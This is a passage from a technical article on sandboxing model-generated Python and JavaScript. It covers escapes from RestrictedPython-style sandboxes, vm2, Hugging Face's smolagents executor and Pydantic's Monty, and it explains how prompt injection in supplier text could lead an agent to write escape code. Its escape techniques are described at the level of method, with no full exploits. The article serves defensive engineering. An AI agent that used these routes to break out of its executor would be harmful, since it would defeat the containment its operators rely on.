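Even a correct list of permitted modules protects the sandbox only if Python loads the intended files. Chris Angelico, a participant in Ribbens's challenge, put a file called `hashlib.py` in the working directory. The sandbox permitted `hashlib`, so it loaded his file, which gave him access to any module. Ribbens replied that an attacker who can create files there has already compromised the system. That may not be true of a runner like safepyrun, which lets generated code write to the current directory. If Python searches the same directory for modules,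 one job can leave a file for the next job to import.

### Methods that Python calls implicitly

A Python class can define special methods that run when other code compares its objects, loops over them or sets an attribute on them, even though that code doesn't explicitly call the methods. If generated code can define classes, it can pass an instance of one to a trusted function, and the function's ordinary operations on that object will run the generated code's methods.

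Stinner used this in one of the challenge's escapes. Ribbens had begun to allow imports, including `functools`, which has a helper for copying selected attributes from one function to another. The helper ran with Python's unrestricted attribute functions. Stinner used it to copy a forbidden attribute, the globals of a permitted function, onto an object of his own. His object's class defined the special method that Python calls when code sets an attribute, so the helper passed the globals to that method. The syntax check found nothing to reject because his code never accessed a forbidden attribute directly.

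Ribbens called it "pretty clever" and cut his list of modules from 23 to four. Stinner objected that this didn't fix the underlying problem, since every remaining module still ran with the real built-ins.

vm2 had a comparable bug in 2026. In JavaScript, code can install a setter, a function that runs whenever something assigns to a particular property. GitLab describes how sandboxed code could install one on the object that all arrays inherit from. When vm2 then put together an error report in an array, it triggered the setter, and the sandboxed code could intercept each line. On 1 May the maintainers had repaired a similar flaw and written down a rule that vm2's internal containers must never run sandbox code. Another part of vm2 was still breaking the rule.

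The fix for `map_row` is simple because a function that converts prices doesn't need to define classes. The syntax check can reject class definitions, and a host that uses RestrictedPython can leave out `__metaclass__`, which class definitions require.

### Changes to permitted objects and guards

A permitted module, like the shared `RATES` dictionary, can hold data that the host also uses. Python's `decimal` module does exact decimal arithmetic and keeps its settings, such as the number of digits, in a context object. Angelico found that code inside Ribbens's sandbox got the host's context. In the price-list job, a function that reduced the number of digits could change later calculations elsewhere in the host. Ribbens removed `decimal`. Angelico also suspected the cache of search patterns inside `re`, which the host and the sandbox share, but nobody demonstrated an attack on it.

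The vm2 documentation has an example of the same problem. The host shares an object containing a function that adds two numbers. The sandboxed code replaces the function with one that subtracts, and the host then gets 0 for 1 + 1. vm2 can freeze a shared object to prevent this.

A sandbox's guards are a more valuable target. A function with a parameter named `_getattr_` would use that parameter in place of RestrictedPython's attribute guard, because Python checks local names first. The compiler's ban on leading underscores should prevent this, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) reports that the ban missed positional-only parameters, which come before a `/` in the parameter list. Code could therefore bypass the host's rules on reading and writing, which could lead to arbitrary command execution if the application also handled the resulting objects carelessly.

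RestrictedPython refuses every kind of syntax node it doesn't recognize, but that didn't help here because Python 3.8 added positional-only parameters as a new field of a node that the compiler already permitted. Anyone who writes a syntax check should therefore review new fields as well as new nodes when upgrading Python. The `load` function shown earlier doesn't check parameter names either. This is harmless because `load` uses no guards, but it would matter if someone added them.

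### Memory-safety bugs

The routes so far use Python as designed, but code may also escape through a memory-safety bug, a mistake in the interpreter's C code that lets a program read or change memory it should not. In type confusion, for example, the interpreter treats an object of one type as if it were another. Code that can exploit such a bug may be able to take control of the process despite restrictions on the names and attributes it can use.

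Tenable's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) describes a type confusion bug in CPython from version 3.11 up to, but not including, 3.13.2. Code could trigger the bug with `try/except*`, a statement for handling several errors at once. RestrictedPython had allowed this statement since November 2022. Its maintainers could not fix CPython itself, so they banned the statement in January 2025, noting on PyPI that it was probably not useful in RestrictedPython.

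In Ribbens's challenge, Serhiy Storchaka crashed the interpreter with a few lines that wrapped an iterator in a million filters. David Wilson warned in the same thread that a capable attacker can turn almost any crash into control of the system. Stinner counted about 20,000 lines of C implementing the string type alone and asked whether Ribbens had reviewed them all. Steven D'Aprano objected that the internals of a string method don't matter if it can only return a string, so an auditor would need to examine only the 44 public string methods. His argument holds for leaks of Python objects, but he admitted that a memory-safety bug would be an exception. The amount of C code that generated code can reach is a fair measure of the risk from such bugs.

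### What happened to earlier Python sandboxes

Python's old restricted mode came with two modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`, for preparing the environment. According to O'Reilly, the mode hid internals such as `__dict__`, the attribute that exposes the contents of modules, classes and instances. Python 2.2 then introduced a new kind of class that gave code more ways to escape, and nobody took the time to fix them. The developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3, released in 2003. The change to classes had made `rexec` unsafe even though it had support from the interpreter, which later projects lacked.

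Stinner's pysandbox tried to remove the dangerous attributes from Python's internal types, including functions and frames. He later told Ribbens that the project failed because of warnings and tracebacks. To display them, CPython opens source files directly from C, which restrictions written in Python couldn't prevent. His protections had also become so strict that hardly anything beyond a "hello world" program would run. In 2013 he gave up, concluding in a post quoted by healeycodes that "putting a sandbox in CPython is the wrong design". He reasoned that a security product needs a code base small enough to audit. For pysandbox, an audit would have had to cover the whole Python core, where two directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

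The 2016 challenge on the Python developers' mailing list ended without agreement. Readers found the `exec` flaw within about an hour and the coroutine escape soon after, and Stinner found the `functools` escape on the fourth day. Ribbens argued that the core of his idea had survived, since the `exec` flaw was a plain bug and Stinner's escape depended on imports, which Ribbens regretted adding. After he blocked underscores and frame attributes, nobody in the thread escaped from the version without imports, although Storchaka crashed it.

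That is weak evidence for a very restricted Python. Maciej Fijalkowski, a developer of the alternative interpreter PyPy, pointed out that a real attacker will spend more than five minutes and won't be reading the list. Ribbens called the code an experiment and told people not to use it for anything real.

### vm2 and the same pattern in JavaScript

In-process JavaScript sandboxes such as vm2 have much the same problem, although the language's internals differ. According to its documentation, vm2 places proxies between the sandbox and the host. A proxy is an object that intercepts every operation on another object. A JavaScript object leads to the function that constructed it, just as a Python value leads to its class. If even one host object reaches the sandbox without a proxy, code can follow it to functions that run with the host's rights.

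The notice for version 3.9.19 on Yarn's *vm2* page warns of critical security issues, states that maintenance has ended and recommends the isolated-vm package. Work on vm2 later resumed, and new escapes followed. BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escape in vm2 Library Allows Remote Code Execution* covers CVE-2026-22709 and tells users to install version 3.10.3 because 3.10.1 is still unsafe.

Several of the later escapes in 2026 used features of recent Node.js releases:

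| Advisory | Feature | Node.js version | vm2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26332 | `SuppressedError`, a newer type of error | 24 | 3.10.4 affected |
| CVE-2026-26956 | WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled code | 25 | 3.10.5 has the repair |
| CVE-2026-47210 | A way for WebAssembly to wait for JavaScript results | 26 | 3.11.4 has the repair |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) both report that attackers could run arbitrary code. OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* explains how the newest escape works. A feature in newer versions of Node.js produced an error object that belonged to the host, and a rarely used path delivered it to sandboxed code without the usual protection. Upgrading Node.js, which normally improves security, could therefore open a new way out of vm2.

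Some fixes have also been too narrow. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026), published in August, reports that attackers could defeat the fix for an earlier escape by adding one more layer to an indirect function call. One entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists four earlier reports of attacks using the same technique and states that "it was never patched". The maintainers had apparently blocked the individual attacks but not the technique itself.

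The vm2 project page opens with a security disclaimer, and its maintainers write that researchers will probably find more bypasses. They recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. vm2 may still suit code from fairly trusted authors, such as code for internal tools, if it is used with other layers of security.

### Whether a smaller language is enough

Stinner's claim that nobody can sandbox CPython from within has held up well for anything close to the full language. Generated code runs in the same process as everything an attacker would want to steal, and it can reach nearly all of it through introspection. Each Python release can add another route, and the defender has to find them all because an attacker needs only one.

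Ribbens reasonably replied that the interpreter could start with almost nothing and add features back one at a time. Initially, it would evaluate only single expressions instead of whole programs, with no built-ins, generators or small inline functions. He also objected to demands for a formal proof, since people run strangers' JavaScript in their browsers every day without one. But browser makers designed their JavaScript engines to handle hostile code, and vm2 shows how much of that protection is lost when the code runs next to a host's objects.

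Angelico agreed that a calculator for numbers is easy to secure. He and Stinner thought that someone who needs only that should write a separate evaluator instead of stripping down Python. Whoever writes the evaluator decides exactly which operations exist and can, for example, limit the size of numbers. Ribbens doubted that this gains much once the evaluator can call functions and methods. Escapes from asteval and Hugging Face's smolagents executor, which both evaluate the syntax tree themselves, support his doubt to some extent.

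Angelico's better argument was for embedding a different language, such as Lua. A flaw in Python running inside Python tends to expose the entire host, while a flaw in an embedded Lua interpreter exposes only what that flaw allows, provided that the host hasn't passed Lua powerful objects. Fijalkowski recommended PyPy's sandbox for a similar reason. It sends every external call through a proxy, so a reviewer only has to check a couple of pages of code instead of the whole interpreter. A separate interpreter can still have memory-safety bugs, as Pydantic's Monty has had.

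An in-process sandbox for full Python remains useful against accidents. One example is Hermetic, a Python tool that blocks network access, file writes and other side effects. Its *Threat Model* states that the tool "is not a security boundary" and lists known ways around it. For example, a library that stored a reference to a network function before Hermetic started can keep using the original. The maintainers recommend Hermetic for tests and for error-prone plugins or models. For hostile code, they would run it inside an OS-level sandbox, where its error messages are more helpful than the kernel's. Ribbens, who also distrusted operating-system sandboxes, said he might trust a restricted Python inside one.

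The strict syntax list for `map_row` defines a very small language with one permitted attribute and no imports, classes, generators or exception handling, so the Python-level escapes described here don't work against it. A memory-safety bug in the few operations it allows could still let code escape. Anyone extending the list should take the most care with attributes, because nearly every escape depends on reading a forbidden one. Python's `match` statement can read an attribute without producing an `Attribute` node, so adding it would let code bypass the attribute check. Conditions, comparisons and a few more string methods are much safer additions. If a job needs classes or whole modules, its builder should assume that hostile code will eventually escape the interpreter, and should therefore put an OS-level boundary around the process.

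## How the smolagents executor restricts code and how it was broken

In smolagents, an agent writes each action as Python code, and `LocalPythonExecutor` runs it on the user's machine. Hugging Face wrote its own evaluator for this rather than stripping down CPython. The evaluator goes through the syntax tree and carries out every operation itself. Angelico and Stinner recommended a similar approach for a simple calculator, but this evaluator covers a large part of Python. Three advisories since 2025 describe ways for code to break out of it, and Hugging Face now tells users not to rely on it for security.

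### How the executor runs code

The executor parses the source, then calls one of its own Python functions for each node, such as `evaluate_call` for a function call or `evaluate_attribute` for an attribute. Like RestrictedPython, it refuses any kind of node it has no function for. Unlike RestrictedPython, which gives the rewritten code back to Python to run, the smolagents executor never passes the generated code to `exec()`.

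The security guide from Hugging Face and the current reference page, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, describe most of the restrictions:

| What the executor limits | How |
|---|---|
| Imports | Code may import 11 standard modules, including `re`, `math` and `random`, plus any that the host adds |
| Functions | Code may call functions in the executor's own table, functions that the host adds, and functions that it has defined or imported itself |
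| Values | The executor checks each result for dangerous modules and functions |
| Dunder attributes | The executor refuses them, though several versions did so incompletely |
| Operations | The executor counts elementary operations up to a cap and stops a `while` loop after 1,000,000 passes |
| Time | A run may take 30 seconds, unless the host changes the limit |
| Printed text | The executor collects it separately, up to 50,000 characters |

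The executor permits whole modules, unlike the `SimpleNamespace` shown earlier, which exposes only `re.sub`. `random` imports `os`, so code that may use `random` could reach `os` through it. The executor tries to prevent this by inspecting the value each step produces and stopping the run with an error if that value is the `os` module. According to Hugging Face, this check also blocks `subprocess`, `shutil` and `exec`. The check therefore works largely as a blacklist, although the import list is a whitelist.

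Setting up the executor for `map_row` takes a few lines:

```python
from smolagents.local_python_executor import LocalPythonExecutor

executor = LocalPythonExecutor([], timeout_seconds=5)
executor.send_tools({})   # loads the executor's table of functions
executor(source)          # defines map_row inside the executor
```

The empty list means that the host adds no imports to the 11 defaults. When `map_row` later runs, the evaluator works through its first line from the inside out:

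```python
amount = row['price'].replace(' EUR', '').replace(',', '.')
```

| Part of the line | What the evaluator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `row` | Looks up the name among the function's variables | The dictionary for one product |
| `['price']` | Takes the item from the dictionary | `'12,50 EUR'` |
| `.replace(' EUR', '')` | Gets the method from the string and calls it | `'12,50'` |
| `.replace(',', '.')` | Does the same with the new string | `'12.50'` |
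| `amount =` | Stores the value under that name | |

Nothing in this line is forbidden, so the result is the same as in ordinary Python. If the model had added a call to `open`, the evaluator would not have found that name in its table and would have raised an error.

The evaluator repeats this work for every row, whereas the syntax check in `load` runs only once. If the generated code loops over all 100,000 rows in one run, the default limit of 30 seconds leaves 0.3 milliseconds per row, which may be tight for an evaluator written in Python. The executor also keeps its variables between runs. This lets an agent build on its earlier steps, but a shop should create a new executor for each customer, or one job could read another's variables.

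### Why one missing check exposes the host

The string `'12,50 EUR'` inside the executor is an ordinary CPython string, and the evaluator calls CPython's `replace` method on it. So the path described earlier from a string to `open` still exists, and the executor can only try to keep code from following it.

The smolagents evaluator therefore has to check every operation that could reach a forbidden object. Many Python constructs read attributes. An expression such as `a.b` does so explicitly, a method call has to fetch the method, and a `with` statement fetches the two methods that open and close a resource. RestrictedPython rewrites ordinary attribute reads to go through one guard, `_getattr_`. The smolagents evaluator instead has a separate function for each kind of node, and if one function lacks the check, code can use it to bypass the checks in all the others.

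The evaluator also calls real Python functions and cannot check what happens inside them. When generated code calls `getattr`, the evaluator processes a function call with two arguments, while CPython does the attribute lookup. Refusing unknown syntax doesn't help with either problem, because the code uses only syntax that the evaluator supports.

### CVE-2025-5120: permitted functions

NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape from version 1.14.0 in which attackers used permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The executor checked code before and during the run, but the checks were inadequate.

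Miggo's *CVE-2025-5120* traces part of the problem to how the evaluator looked up names. When code referred to a built-in such as `getattr`, the evaluator returned the real function without any protection. The executor was supposed to stop code from reaching a dangerous module through a permitted one, but the evaluator could not check attribute lookups made inside `getattr`. Code could therefore use `getattr` to read blocked attributes, such as the `sys` module that Python's `warnings` module holds.

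Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0 by wrapping such functions so that the executor checks what they return. Agents that need `getattr` can still use it, but the strict list for `map_row` leaves it out.

### CVE-2025-9959: dunder attributes

Version 1.17.0 was still open to another escape. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reports that the executor's check on dunder attributes was incomplete. Code could call one dunder method to fetch other dunder attributes by name, then follow the class tree under `object` to a class that starts other programs. JFrog's demonstration imports nothing, so a shorter list of allowed imports would not have prevented it. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) lists every version from 0.1.0 up to the fix as affected.

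JFrog notes that an attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write such code. That is an obstacle when the agent sees only its owner's data, but the price-list runner puts suppliers' text in the prompt, and that text could contain an injection.

Version 1.21.0 fixed the flaw by blocking calls to dunder methods. When Hugging Face announced the fix, it warned that the local executor was still not fully isolated and that untrusted code should run in a remote executor. JFrog advised against using the local executor at all, even with the fix. It suggested smolagents' WebAssembly executor instead, but the reference page for version 1.26.0 no longer lists it.

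### CVE-2026-4963: the incomplete repair

The repair in 1.21.0 did not cover every way of reading an attribute. Eric-z (2026), in *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693*, showed that an augmented assignment could bypass it. An augmented assignment such as `total += 1` changes a value in place. If the target is an attribute, as in `order.total += 1`, the evaluator has to read the attribute, add to it and write it back.

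Hugging Face had put the new check in `evaluate_attribute`, but `evaluate_augassign`, which handles augmented assignments, never called that function. It read the attribute with its own helper. Neither that helper nor the code that wrote the new value checked for dunder names, so generated code could read and replace attributes that the executor was supposed to protect. Eric-z reports that this gives an attacker full control over the host.

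NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* covers the same weakness in the functions that handle calls and `with` statements. It adds that an exploit is public and that Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter. A better repair would send every attribute read and write through one checked function, so that the check would also cover any new kind of statement.

The public records list no fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), updated on 6 May, says that no solution is available and lists versions up to 1.25.0.dev0, a development version, as affected. The final version of 1.25.0 came out on 14 May, according to Roucher's *smolagents 1.25.0* (2026), so GitLab's range doesn't show whether that release is safe.

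Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* is more recent and lists an unfixed code-injection flaw in the executor that affects every version from 1.21.0 onwards. The range starts at the release with the incomplete repair, which suggests a connection to CVE-2026-4963. But Snyk describes a different trigger, in which code defines a class with a hostile `__str__` or `__repr__` method and `str()` is then called on an instance. This could be one of the routes in the CVE or a separate flaw. Either way, builders should assume that code can escape the executor in 1.26.0.

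Researchers have reported escapes beyond these three CVEs. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents*, a list of reports on a bug-bounty platform, shows a $250 award for CVE-2025-5120. huntr marked two other reports of escapes from the executor as duplicates and one against version 1.13.0 as "informative". The duplicates may describe known flaws, so the list doesn't give a reliable count. GitLab has separate advisories for the package on web requests from inside the executor and on pickle, Python's format for stored objects.

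### Why the severity scores differ

Most vulnerability databases use CVSS, a scoring system that turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. Different answers have produced very different scores for the same smolagents flaws.

OSV has two records for CVE-2025-5120. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates it 7.6 (high), while *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates it 9.9 (critical). The records rate the amount of damage the same but differ on whether a user has to take part in the attack and whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. The higher score fits the price list better because the job runs unattended and code that escapes the evaluator can reach everything the host's account can.

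The scores for CVE-2025-9959 are close, at 7.6 from JFrog and 7.2 from Mend.io, but those for CVE-2026-4963 range from 2.1 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) alone lists 2.1 (low), 6.3 (medium) and 7.5 (high), each under a different version of CVSS. NVD shows 5.3 and GitLab 6.3. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) gives 10 under CVSS 3 but has an overall label of "medium".

GitLab assumes little damage to the host's data and services in its score, while Tenable assumes severe damage. If Eric-z is right that an attacker gains full control of the host, the low estimates are hard to defend. A rule that automatically blocks only packages scoring above 7 would block or allow this one depending on which database it used. A builder learns more from checking whether text from outsiders can reach the model's prompt than from either score.

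### How the documentation changed

In an early version of its security guide, Hugging Face called the evaluator "more secure" than ordinary Python and "designed for security", but admitted that it was not watertight. For example, a model could use a permitted image package to save thousands of pictures and fill the disk. Hugging Face thought this unlikely if users had chosen the model themselves, and reported that it had never seen the executor damage the company's systems.

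By version 1.13.0, the guide listed threats, including prompt injection, and advised cautious users to use a remote sandbox. When Hugging Face added the check on values, it wrote that local execution was "NEVER 100% safe".

However, Hugging Face still described the restrictions on imports and built-ins as "making it suitable for running untrusted code" on the reference page for version 1.25.0, almost seven weeks after CVE-2026-4963 became public. A developer who looked up the class there without reading the guide could reasonably have used it as a security boundary.

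In the documentation for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face replaced that sentence with a statement that the executor "is not a security sandbox". The *smolagents* project description on PyPI warns that code can bypass the restrictions and that nobody should use the executor to run untrusted code.

The new wording is accurate, but it should have come earlier. Once maintainers no longer claim that a component is a security boundary, they have less reason to treat each new escape as urgent, so anyone who still depends on the executor for security should not wait for a version that fixes CVE-2026-4963.

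### What the executor is still good for

The executor handles a model's ordinary mistakes well. If `map_row` contains an endless `while` loop, the run ends with an error instead of blocking the host. If the code tries to import `os`, the error message lists the modules the code may import, and the agent can return that message to the model for another attempt. The executor also needs no container or separate service, so it is convenient for testing an agent on data the developer trusts.

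These benefits depend on keeping the import list short. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* recommends limiting generated code to tool calls, logic, arithmetic and text handling, and writing a dedicated tool with its own restrictions for anything that uses a database or the internet. `map_row` follows this advice. An added package can undo the other limits. Hugging Face's image example saves 10,000 files, which is well within the limit of one million iterations for a `while` loop.

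A host can also run the strict syntax check from `load` before passing the source to the executor. The check would have stopped the published escape in CVE-2025-9959 because it allows no attribute except `replace`. It would also have stopped the one in CVE-2026-4963 because it rejects augmented assignments. To stop the one in CVE-2025-5120, it would also have to reject the name `getattr`, which the executor provides. With such a check, the executor mainly adds limits on loops and time, and a separate record of printed text.

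The shop has to expect hostile text from suppliers, so even this combination should not be its only barrier. The executor is still useful inside a container that holds no passwords and has no network access. It catches common mistakes early and returns clear errors to the model, while the container limits what code that escapes the executor can reach.

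## Interpreters that start with no access to the host

The smolagents executor works with CPython's own strings and functions, so a single missing check can expose the host. A new interpreter can avoid this problem if it has its own strings, functions and classes and contains no code for opening files or network connections. Generated code can then affect the outside world only through the host functions that the developer chooses to supply. Those functions run on the host with the host's authority.

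Monty, the interpreter that Pydantic released in early 2026, is the most thoroughly tested example for model-written Python. Starlark, an older language for build files, leaves out more of Python. CaMeL, a research system, also records where each value came from.

### What Monty leaves out

Monty, which is written in Rust, translates Python source into compact instructions called bytecode and runs them on its own virtual machine. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, it uses neither CPython nor any C libraries. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that if the host grants nothing, generated code cannot read a file or an environment variable, open a connection or start a program, because "the capability does not exist in the bytecode VM".

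The path from a string to `open` described earlier therefore doesn't work in Monty. A string there belongs to Monty's own string type, and no chain of attributes connects it to the host's Python objects. Monty also safely supports some built-ins that a CPython runner has to refuse. Code run by `eval` or `exec` stays inside the same virtual machine with the same limits, and `open` works only on files the host has made available.

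The two exceptions are that, by default, generated code can read the clock and the `random` module takes its seed from the operating system. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because it lets code measure elapsed time. The host can freeze the clock and fix the seed, which also makes a job repeatable.

### Running `map_row` in Monty

The price-list function needs no host functions at all:

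```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

with Monty(request_timeout=60) as pool:
    with pool.checkout(limits={'max_feed_duration_secs': 30}) as session:
        session.feed_run(source)       # defines map_row
        result = session.feed_run(
            '[map_row(row) for row in rows]', inputs={'rows': rows}
        )
```

`Monty()` creates a pool of worker processes, and `checkout()` reserves one of them for a session. A session keeps its variables between calls to `feed_run` (Pydantic, 2026, notes for version 1.7.0), so the second call can use the function the first one defined. The two time limits stop endless loops.

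This version sends the whole list to the worker at once. If `map_row` raises an error at row 70,000, the host gets no results. Calling `feed_run` once per row would show which row failed, but would need 100,000 exchanges with the worker. Batches of perhaps a thousand rows are a sensible compromise.

Monty supports much more Python than it did at first. The February version had no classes, `match` statements or `with` statements. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the page for a hosted version of Monty, now lists dataclasses, `match`, asynchronous functions and modules such as `json`, `re` and `datetime`. Third-party packages remain unavailable, so a model that uses `pandas` in its mapping function has to rewrite the function without it.

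According to Pydantic's *Python language / parser*, Monty classes cannot use metaclasses or inherit from native types such as `dict`, and Monty supports only some of the special methods that Python calls implicitly. If the source contains unsupported syntax, Monty rejects it before running any code. Pydantic aims for the features Monty does support to behave exactly as they do in CPython 3.14, and documents each known difference.

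These gaps matter less for a model than for a human programmer with existing code. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, points out that a model can read the error message and try another approach. Returning to the project in May, Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, found it mainly useful for transforming data, branching, looping and calling a few trusted tools, a description that fits `map_row` well.

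### How generated code reaches the host

Suppose the shop wants prices in euros and lets the generated code look up exchange rates. The host passes `external_lookup={'rate': rate}` to `feed_run`, and the model writes `rate('SEK')`. Monty handles the call in four steps:

1. The code refers to `rate`, which it has not defined, so Monty sends the name to the host.
2. The host finds a function under that name in the table and returns a stand-in for it. If the table had no such name, the code would get a `NameError`.
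3. When the code calls the stand-in, Monty suspends execution and sends the host the function's name and the argument `'SEK'`.
4. The host runs the real function and returns the rate, and Monty resumes the code.

The generated code never receives the Python function itself, so it can't follow the function's `__globals__` attribute, as it could with `re.sub` in CPython. The function still runs with all the host's rights, so one that fetches any URL it is given would give the code network access. The host therefore has to check the arguments the code passes.

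A developer can also control each suspension by hand. `feed_start` pauses at every host call and returns a snapshot with the function's name and arguments, which the host can inspect before continuing. The host can save the snapshot, wait a day for a person to approve the call, and resume in another process. Pydantic says a snapshot is a few kilobytes. Monty doesn't check who made a snapshot, so a forged one could request host calls or carry different resource limits. A host that stores snapshots where others can write should sign them and verify the signature before loading.

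When a job needs an object with several methods, the developer can wrap it in `ClassInstance` and list the attributes and methods that generated code may use. None are allowed by default. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also specified how to wrap that object. This prevents the kind of accident that Agenta had with `numpy`.

Imports work similarly. The host supplies a table of modules, and Monty never searches the host's installed packages. If a module isn't in the table, Monty may look for a file of that name among the files available to the generated code. Unlike the file in Angelico's escape, this file runs inside the sandbox, so it can't do anything the importing code couldn't already do.

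The host gives the code access to files by mounting a directory under a virtual path. The code might see a folder of supplier lists as `/data`, but it cannot see the folder's real location. The host can make the mount read-only, let the code change the real files, or use an overlay. According to Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)*, changes in an overlay disappear when the current call to `feed_run` ends.

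Such arrangements are often vulnerable to a path like `../../etc/passwd`, which climbs out of the permitted directory. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can do the same. Monty's host component opens the mounted directory once and performs every later operation relative to that open directory, so no path can lead above it. The component also refuses links with absolute targets. Renaming or replacing the directory doesn't redirect the mount, which matters because the generated code may be able to rename things inside it.

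### Three rounds of Hack Monty

Pydantic tested the design with a contest to break it. *Hack Monty* (Colvin, 2026) announced the first round on 20 April, with a prize of $5,000. Anyone could send Python code to a public server, which ran it in Monty with no other sandbox, to try to read a secret from a file or an environment variable.

| | Dates in 2026 | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | From 20 April | $5,000 | Broken in under 48 hours |
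| Round 2 | End of May to August | $10,000 | No escape |
| Round 3 | August | $20,000 | No result given |

Hewitt (2026), in *Hack Monty*, counts 65 submissions and almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses in round 1. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won the full prize by running his own native code on the server and reading the environment variable. Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for a weakness in the server's virtual file system that did not expose the secret.

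One participant also caused a false alarm by writing a fake secret to the virtual path `/app/secret.txt`. Several others read it and thought they had won. Pydantic blamed the interface of `OSAccess`, the component that answers file requests, which was so confusing that its own author had misused it. Monty's interpreter wasn't at fault, but the mistake still let one participant's code change what others saw. The same mistake in the price-list job could show one shop another shop's files.

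Prefect and Hugging Face helped pay for the prize in round 2. Prefect, which runs Monty by default in one of its tools, said in Pydantic's announcement that it contributed because "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" when an interpreter is embedded in the host process. Nobody escaped or read either secret. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* mentions useful reports of crashes and of gaps in the resource limits, but it doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell whether round 2 was as severe a test as round 1.

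For round 3, Pydantic put Monty behind a remote service and extended the prize to escapes from a mounted directory and crashes of the server itself. In the *Hack Monty* rules, Pydantic asked participants to look for a way to cross the interpreter boundary or get into another participant's session. The service gave every connection its own worker process but added no second sandbox.

Pydantic's product page gives no result for round 3, only that it ran through August. Pydantic had planned to release a stable version after the round, and version 1.7.0, dated 24 November, is labeled "Production/Stable". This suggests that Pydantic found nothing it considered a reason to stop, but somebody may still have escaped. Pydantic now runs a continuous bounty program.

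### How sorting a list broke the sandbox

The winning attack in round 1 combined two bugs. Rust's compiler normally prevents memory-safety bugs by stopping code from reading a value while other code is changing it. This rule is awkward to follow in a Python interpreter, because Python objects refer to one another freely and a simple operation may change one object while reading another. Rust offers safe ways to handle this, but Hewitt reports that they would have made Monty slower and more complicated. Pydantic instead wrote its own mechanism in `unsafe` Rust, where the programmer has to uphold some of the rules that the compiler would otherwise enforce.

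The other bug was in the garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that a program no longer uses. It starts from a set of root objects known to be in use, follows their references, and treats everything else as garbage. Monty's set of roots was incomplete. The attack exploited this through `list.sort`:

1. The attacker's code sorts a list with a key function, which Monty calls on the items during the sort.
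2. The key function causes the garbage collector to run.
3. The list being sorted is missing from the roots, so the collector frees it.
4. The attacker's code puts an object with chosen contents, such as a string of bytes, in its place.
5. The sort continues and treats the new object as the old list, which lets the attacker take control of the process.

This is a use-after-free, a kind of memory-safety bug. If the code had used only safe Rust, the collector's mistake would probably have shut the program down without letting the attacker run anything. Pydantic had tested the `unsafe` code with Miri, a tool that looks for such errors, and had documented the conditions the code depended on, but neither step covered the possibility of a faulty garbage collector.

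Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw by adding the missing objects to the roots. Pydantic also reviewed the remaining `unsafe` code, and Hewitt said he was confident that Monty had no other memory-safety problems, but he conceded that the collector's design still didn't rule out missing roots. He also described the flaw as the only one found in over a million attacks, which overstates the test because requests to a public server include harmless experiments and many attempts at the same idea.

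### What Pydantic changed afterwards

The February announcement promoted Monty as an interpreter that runs inside the host process. On a server, the Python and JavaScript packages now run Monty only in a pool of separate worker processes, so a crash ends one session and the pool starts a new worker. Rust programs can still embed the interpreter directly, without this protection.

Workers start with no environment variables except one system variable on Windows. In round 1, the attacker's code ran in a process that had the secret in an environment variable, which a worker today would not have. The host also treats every message from a worker as untrusted, since an attacker who controls a worker could attack the host with malformed data.

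The pool reuses workers to save time, so a compromised worker could read the data of later sessions until the pool replaces it, by default after 1,000 checkouts. Pydantic recommends setting this number to 1 if the callers don't trust each other. That setting is right for a service that handles price lists from several shops, and it adds little time per list.

A worker process is a weaker boundary than a container. Monty does not restrict the worker's operating-system permissions, so native code that takes control of the worker can open any file its user account can. On Linux, it can usually also read the environment variables of other processes under the same account, including the host's. Starting the worker with an empty environment keeps secrets out of its own memory but does not prevent this access. A builder who wants to contain an escape should run the workers in a container, or at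 least under a separate account.

The stronger option is to run the workers on another machine. An attacker who escapes Monty then controls that machine, which doesn't need to hold any of the application's passwords. Pydantic sells this as a hosted service called Agent Sandboxes. Host functions still run in the application, so they need the same care. The builder also has to know what the remote machine is running, because Monty's client can connect to ordinary CPython with no sandbox.

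### Does generated code need a full sandbox?

Pydantic argues that many uses need no full sandbox because an interpreter that starts from nothing exposes only what its builders add, whereas builders who start from a complete computer and remove the dangerous parts will always miss some. The many escapes from restricted CPython support the point about removing dangerous parts.

The flaws in Pydantic's earlier tool, mcp-run-python, also support the case for starting with no host access. The tool ran Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly, inside a JavaScript program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that generated Python could reach the surrounding JavaScript environment through a bridge the tool left open. A second flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026), let the code contact services on the host machine because the outer sandbox was too permissive. The project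 is archived and unlikely to receive a fix. Both flaws came from mistakes in configuring powerful components, and Monty has far less to configure, but they also show that Pydantic can misjudge a security boundary.

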